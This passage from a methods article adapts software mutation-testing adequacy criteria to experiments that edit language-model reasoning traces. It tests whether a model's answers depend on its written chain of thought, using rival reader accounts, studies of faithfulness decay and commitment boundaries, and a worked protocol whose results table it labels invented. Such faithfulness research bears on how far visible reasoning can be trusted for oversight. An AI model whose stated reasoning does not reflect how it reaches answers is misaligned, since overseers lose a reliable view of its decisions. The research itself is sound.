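Bergadano and Gunetti argue that no general-purpose set of alternatives is useful, because every problem has its own likely errors. They have the programmer describe the alternatives, then build the tests as follows:

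1. Find an alternative that agrees with the program on all the tests so far.
2. Look for an input on which the two differ, and add it to the tests. If there is none, discard the alternative as equivalent.
3. Repeat until no alternatives remain.

Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, instead proposed eight axioms that any sensible criterion should satisfy. Mutation adequacy satisfies all eight if it doesn't also require the program to pass its tests, while statement and branch coverage satisfy only five. *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria* added more axioms, and Parrish and Zweben (1991), in *Analysis and refinement of software test data adequacy properties*, found that several of the 11 properties published by then depended on one another.

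Three of Weyuker's axioms are useful for reasoning traces. *Monotonicity* means that adding tests to an adequate set can't make it inadequate. But adding edits can distort a mutation score. In one case, 60 extra edits to the answer line raised the score from 0.25 to 0.70.

*Antiextensionality* says that two programs can compute the same function and still need different tests. Weyuker gives two programs that find the position of the largest number in a list. One starts comparing at the second number, while the other starts at the first and so makes a redundant comparison. Four test lists are adequate for the shorter program but not for the longer one, because the redundant comparison corrects most of the errors introduced by one of its mutants. Reasoning traces can differ in the same way. The original pens trace needs only a single edit, but the version with an added check needs a double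 edit.

*Anticomposition* is the principle that tests can be adequate for each part of a program but not for the whole, because a later part may hide an error made by an earlier one. So showing that each step of a trace affects the next doesn't show that the first step affects the answer.

Weyuker also separates adequacy from correctness, since a correct program can be poorly tested. Likewise, an adequate set of edits might show that a model's answers don't depend on its trace.

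### Separating rival accounts of a model

In a reasoning check, the alternatives are rival accounts of how the model uses its trace. The following definition carries the software idea over to traces. Let *r*(*a*, *e*) be the answer that account *a* predicts after edit *e*. A set of edits is adequate relative to a list of accounts if, for every pair *a* and *b* on the list, the set contains an edit *e* with:

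*r*(*a*, *e*) ≠ *r*(*b*, *e*)

Ordinary mutation adequacy requires the tests to distinguish each mutant only from the original program. *A Theoretical and Empirical Study of Diversity-aware Mutation Adequacy Criterion* (Shin, Yoo and Bae, 2017) proposed a stricter criterion that also requires the tests to distinguish the mutants from each other, so that no two mutants are killed by exactly the same set of tests.

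Even that can miss differences if the tester records only kills. The delivery mutant that subtracts the fee and the one that charges 6 are duplicates, but they return 15 and 26 for an order of 20, so recording the output distinguishes them. An experimenter who edits traces should likewise record the new answer, not just whether it changed.

The next table shows five edits to the pens example and how the four idealised readers answer after each one. The model has to answer immediately after the text shown.

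| Edit | Trace | Follower | Copier | Ignorer | Corrector | Readers with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early error, rest frozen | 4 x 6 = 26; 24 - 5 = 19; the answer is 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | All four |
| Error carried through | 4 x 6 = 26; 26 - 5 = 21; the answer is 21 | 21 | 21 | 19 | 19 | Follower and copier; ignorer and corrector |
| False last line | 4 x 6 = 24; 24 - 5 = 19; the answer is 17 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 19 | Follower, ignorer and corrector |
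| Error and false last line | 4 x 6 = 26; 26 - 5 = 21; the answer is 17 | 21 | 17 | 19 | 19 | Ignorer and corrector |
| Question hidden | 4 x 6 = 24; 24 - 5 = 19; the answer is 19 | 19 | 19 | None | 19 | Follower, copier and corrector |

No single edit in the table separates all four readers. Only hiding the question separates the ignorer from the corrector, so any adequate set must include that edit. Adding the edit with both an error and a false last line separates the rest, so these two edits form the smallest adequate set. An experimenter who used only the four edits that leave the question visible could not tell a model that checks its reasoning from one that doesn't read it.

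A mutation score would be misleading here. On those four edits, the copier scores 3/4, the follower 2/4, and the other two 0, so the copier appears to depend most on its reasoning even though it doesn't use the steps.

The two edits are adequate only for these four readers. A *fallback reader* works from the question when it can see it and follows the trace only when it can't. It answers 19 in every row of the table, as the corrector does. To separate them, the experimenter can hide the question and give the trace that contains both the error and the false last line. The fallback reader then answers 21, the corrector 19 and the copier 17. Giving that trace twice, once with the question and once without, separates all five readers.

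### Where in the trace to make the edits

The pens trace is short enough to edit every step, but a reasoning model may write hundreds. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the choice of which steps to edit strongly affects the result.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, plant an error in one step, delete everything after it and measure how much confidence the model loses in the correct answer. They use *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next word or word fragment before converting them to probabilities. Let *m* be the highest logit for a correct answer minus the highest logit for anything else, and let *S* be the typical spread of the model's logits. Their measure, *normalised logit difference decay* (NLDD), is then:

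*LD* = *m* / *S*

NLDD = 100 × (*LD* with the original trace − *LD* with the corrupted trace) / |*LD* with the original trace|

Suppose *S* is 2 and the error reduces *m* from 6 to 1.5. *LD* then falls from 3 to 0.75, and NLDD is 75. If the model originally favoured the correct answer, a value above 100 means that it now favours a wrong one, and a negative value means that the error made it more confident in the correct one. *S* is the same in every term and cancels out, so NLDD depends only on the two values of *m*. In this example, 100 × (6 − 1.5)/6 is also 75. Dividing by *S* therefore has no effect on NLDD, although Ye and colleagues say that it makes different models comparable.

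The tests covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on matching brackets, logic puzzles with invented words, and school mathematics, with 100 problems per task. Gemma-2-9B averaged 61.5 on mathematics but −52.5 on the logic puzzles, where it was 99% accurate. A study that used only mathematics would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether Gemma depends on its trace from one that used only the logic puzzles.

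Ye and colleagues define the *reasoning horizon* as the step with the highest average NLDD, excluding the first step. They place it 70% to 85% of the way through the trace and conclude that later steps have little or even a negative effect. Their detailed results range more widely, from about 63% to 100%. The peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8 in mathematics, 9 to 11 of 12 for brackets, and 11 to 16 of 16 for the logic puzzles, where the peak was the last step for two of the models.

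Deleting the later steps also complicates the comparison, because the corrupted trace is then shorter as well as wrong. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low value could mean that the model relies little on the edited step, or that the earlier steps were already enough to reach the answer. Comparing the corrupted trace with a correct one cut at the same step would isolate the effect of the error.

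Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, truncate traces without planting errors. They cut a trace after each sentence, ask for an immediate answer and record the model's confidence in it. The sentence that raises confidence most is the *commitment boundary*. If confidence on the pens question is 20% with no trace, then 30%, 90% and 95% after each successive sentence, the boundary is the second sentence.

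In competition mathematics traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on its answer abruptly. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the trace for gemma-4-26B and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. The model often questioned or rechecked its answer in later sentences, but its confidence barely changed. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so these results cover only traces where reasoning helped.

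The experimenters also changed numbers before or after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's traces for harder competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and 95% if they came after. When they changed 50%, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The setup makes the earlier sentences look more important, because the experimenters cut the trace at the boundary when they edited the first part, but kept the unedited first part when they edited the later sentences.

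Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later sentences have little to no influence on the answer. Yet changing half of the numbers in them changed the answer in 28% of runs. Altering a sentence may change a model's answer even when the model doesn't need that sentence to reach it. This could help explain why the commitment boundary comes earlier than the reasoning horizon, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

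The score therefore depends heavily on which part of the trace the experimenter edits. Suppose an edit changes the answer 40% of the time before the boundary and 5% of the time after it. Editing only early steps gives a score of 0.40, and editing only late steps gives 0.05. Spreading the edits evenly doesn't make models comparable either. With these same rates, a model whose boundary is halfway through the trace would score 0.225, but one whose boundary is a fifth of the way through would score 0.12, because more of its edits fall after the boundary. It is better to report separate scores for steps before and after the boundary.

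The same applies to operators and tasks, because an average over several of them depends on how many edits of each kind the experimenter happened to make.

### Testing less without distorting the result

Covering every combination would take 128,000 runs for 200 questions with 40-step traces, if two operators are applied to each step and each mutated trace is run eight times.

Google's developers had the same problem on a larger scale. Petrović and colleagues describe a system there that creates at most one mutant per line, and only in lines that a developer has changed and that the tests already execute. It skips code such as logging statements, where a surviving mutant would not be worth a new test. It chooses the mutation operator based on which mutants survived in similar code and which ones developers found useful.

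Petrović and colleagues checked whether one mutant per line is enough by generating every mutant their operators allowed for the code involved in the high-priority bugs they studied. In more than 90% of lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none. They also cite early studies by Acree and by Budd, who found that tests written to kill a random 10% of mutants were almost as effective as tests written to kill them all.

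The natural equivalent for traces would be one edit per step, but different operators may have different outcomes at the same step. Google's sampling also can't distort a score, because Google doesn't calculate one. An experimenter could run a small pilot that applies several operators to the same steps, and keep only one operator if the outcomes nearly always agree.

Random sampling leaves the expected score unchanged, but a sample can still rank two test suites in the wrong order, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mutant reduction evaluation*. Suppose edits change one model's answers 50% of the time and another's 60%. With 20 random edits per model, the first model would score higher in about 21% of experiments, and the two would tie in another 10%. Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing mutants and found that the order of the test suites changed least when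 they kept only subsuming mutants, or when they grouped mutants that similar tests kill and took one from each group.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a reasoning model uses its traces when it answers arithmetic word problems and questions that combine several facts, all with numerical answers. The five readers described above are the competing accounts of how the model uses them.

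1. **Choose the questions.** Draw 100 at random for each task, half from those the model usually answers correctly without reasoning and half from those it usually gets wrong. Have the model write one trace for each.
2. **Find the boundary.** Cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and ask for an immediate answer. This locates the boundary roughly, without a cut after every sentence. Choose one calculation before it and one after it at random.
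3. **Make the edits.** Use two operators, a wrong number and a reversed relation, such as adding returned pens instead of subtracting them. Carry each error through the rest of the trace and finish with a different false answer. Work out the answer that the edited steps imply, and replace any edit that implies the original one.
4. **Add the controls.** Run the unedited trace with and without the question, and a version with one step reworded. For edits where the model writes the rest of the trace itself, cut the unedited trace at the same place and let the model continue from there.
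5. **Repeat the runs.** Run each of the nine conditions in the table below eight times per question and average the results for each question. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for a share extends at most about 10 percentage points either way.
6. **Audit the edits.** Have two people check 50 edits that left the answer unchanged and 25 that changed it, without knowing which are which. They should confirm that the edited steps imply the intended answer.
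7. **Read the recoveries.** Where the model continued from an error and still reached its original answer, read 50 of the continuations and count how many openly correct the error.

The nine conditions take 14,400 runs for the two tasks, and only 3,200 of these require the model to write more reasoning. Finding the boundaries takes another 2,000 short answers.

The next table shows invented results for the arithmetic problems, as percentages of runs. A dash means that the outcome doesn't apply.

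| Condition | Original answer | Answer implied by the edited steps | False last line | Another answer | No readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited trace | 94 | – | – | 5 | 1 |
| Reworded step | 93 | – | – | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong number before the boundary | 52 | 28 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong number after the boundary | 80 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Reversed relation before the boundary | 44 | 36 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
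| Unedited trace, question hidden | 90 | – | – | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong number before the boundary, question hidden | 20 | 58 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Unedited trace, model continues | 92 | – | – | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong number before the boundary, model continues | 84 | 8 | – | 7 | 1 |

Averaging the five kinds of edit would give a mutation score of 44%, which is little help in understanding how the model reads its trace. The separate rows are more informative. With the question visible, the model followed a wrong number before the boundary in 28% of runs. Hiding the question raised this to 58%, so the model behaved like the fallback reader in roughly 30% of runs. With the question hidden, it still gave the original answer in 20% of runs, as a corrector would, although it might also have remembered the answer from training. About 12% of runs fit the copier. Very few fit the strict ignorer, because the model almost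 always gave an answer when the question was hidden.

When the model could continue writing, it returned to its original answer in 84% of runs. If 40 of 50 sampled continuations openly corrected the error, most of these recoveries would come from visible checking. The remaining ten would need further tests, such as changing every copy of the value.

These edits can't distinguish a model that follows its written reasoning from one that uses only the last calculation, since both would answer 21 from "4 x 6 = 26; 26 - 5 = 21; the answer is 17". If a critic suggested that the model used only the last calculation, the researcher could cut the trace after "4 x 6 = 26" and ask for an immediate answer. A model that follows its reasoning would still subtract 5 and answer 21, while one that uses only the last calculation would answer 26.
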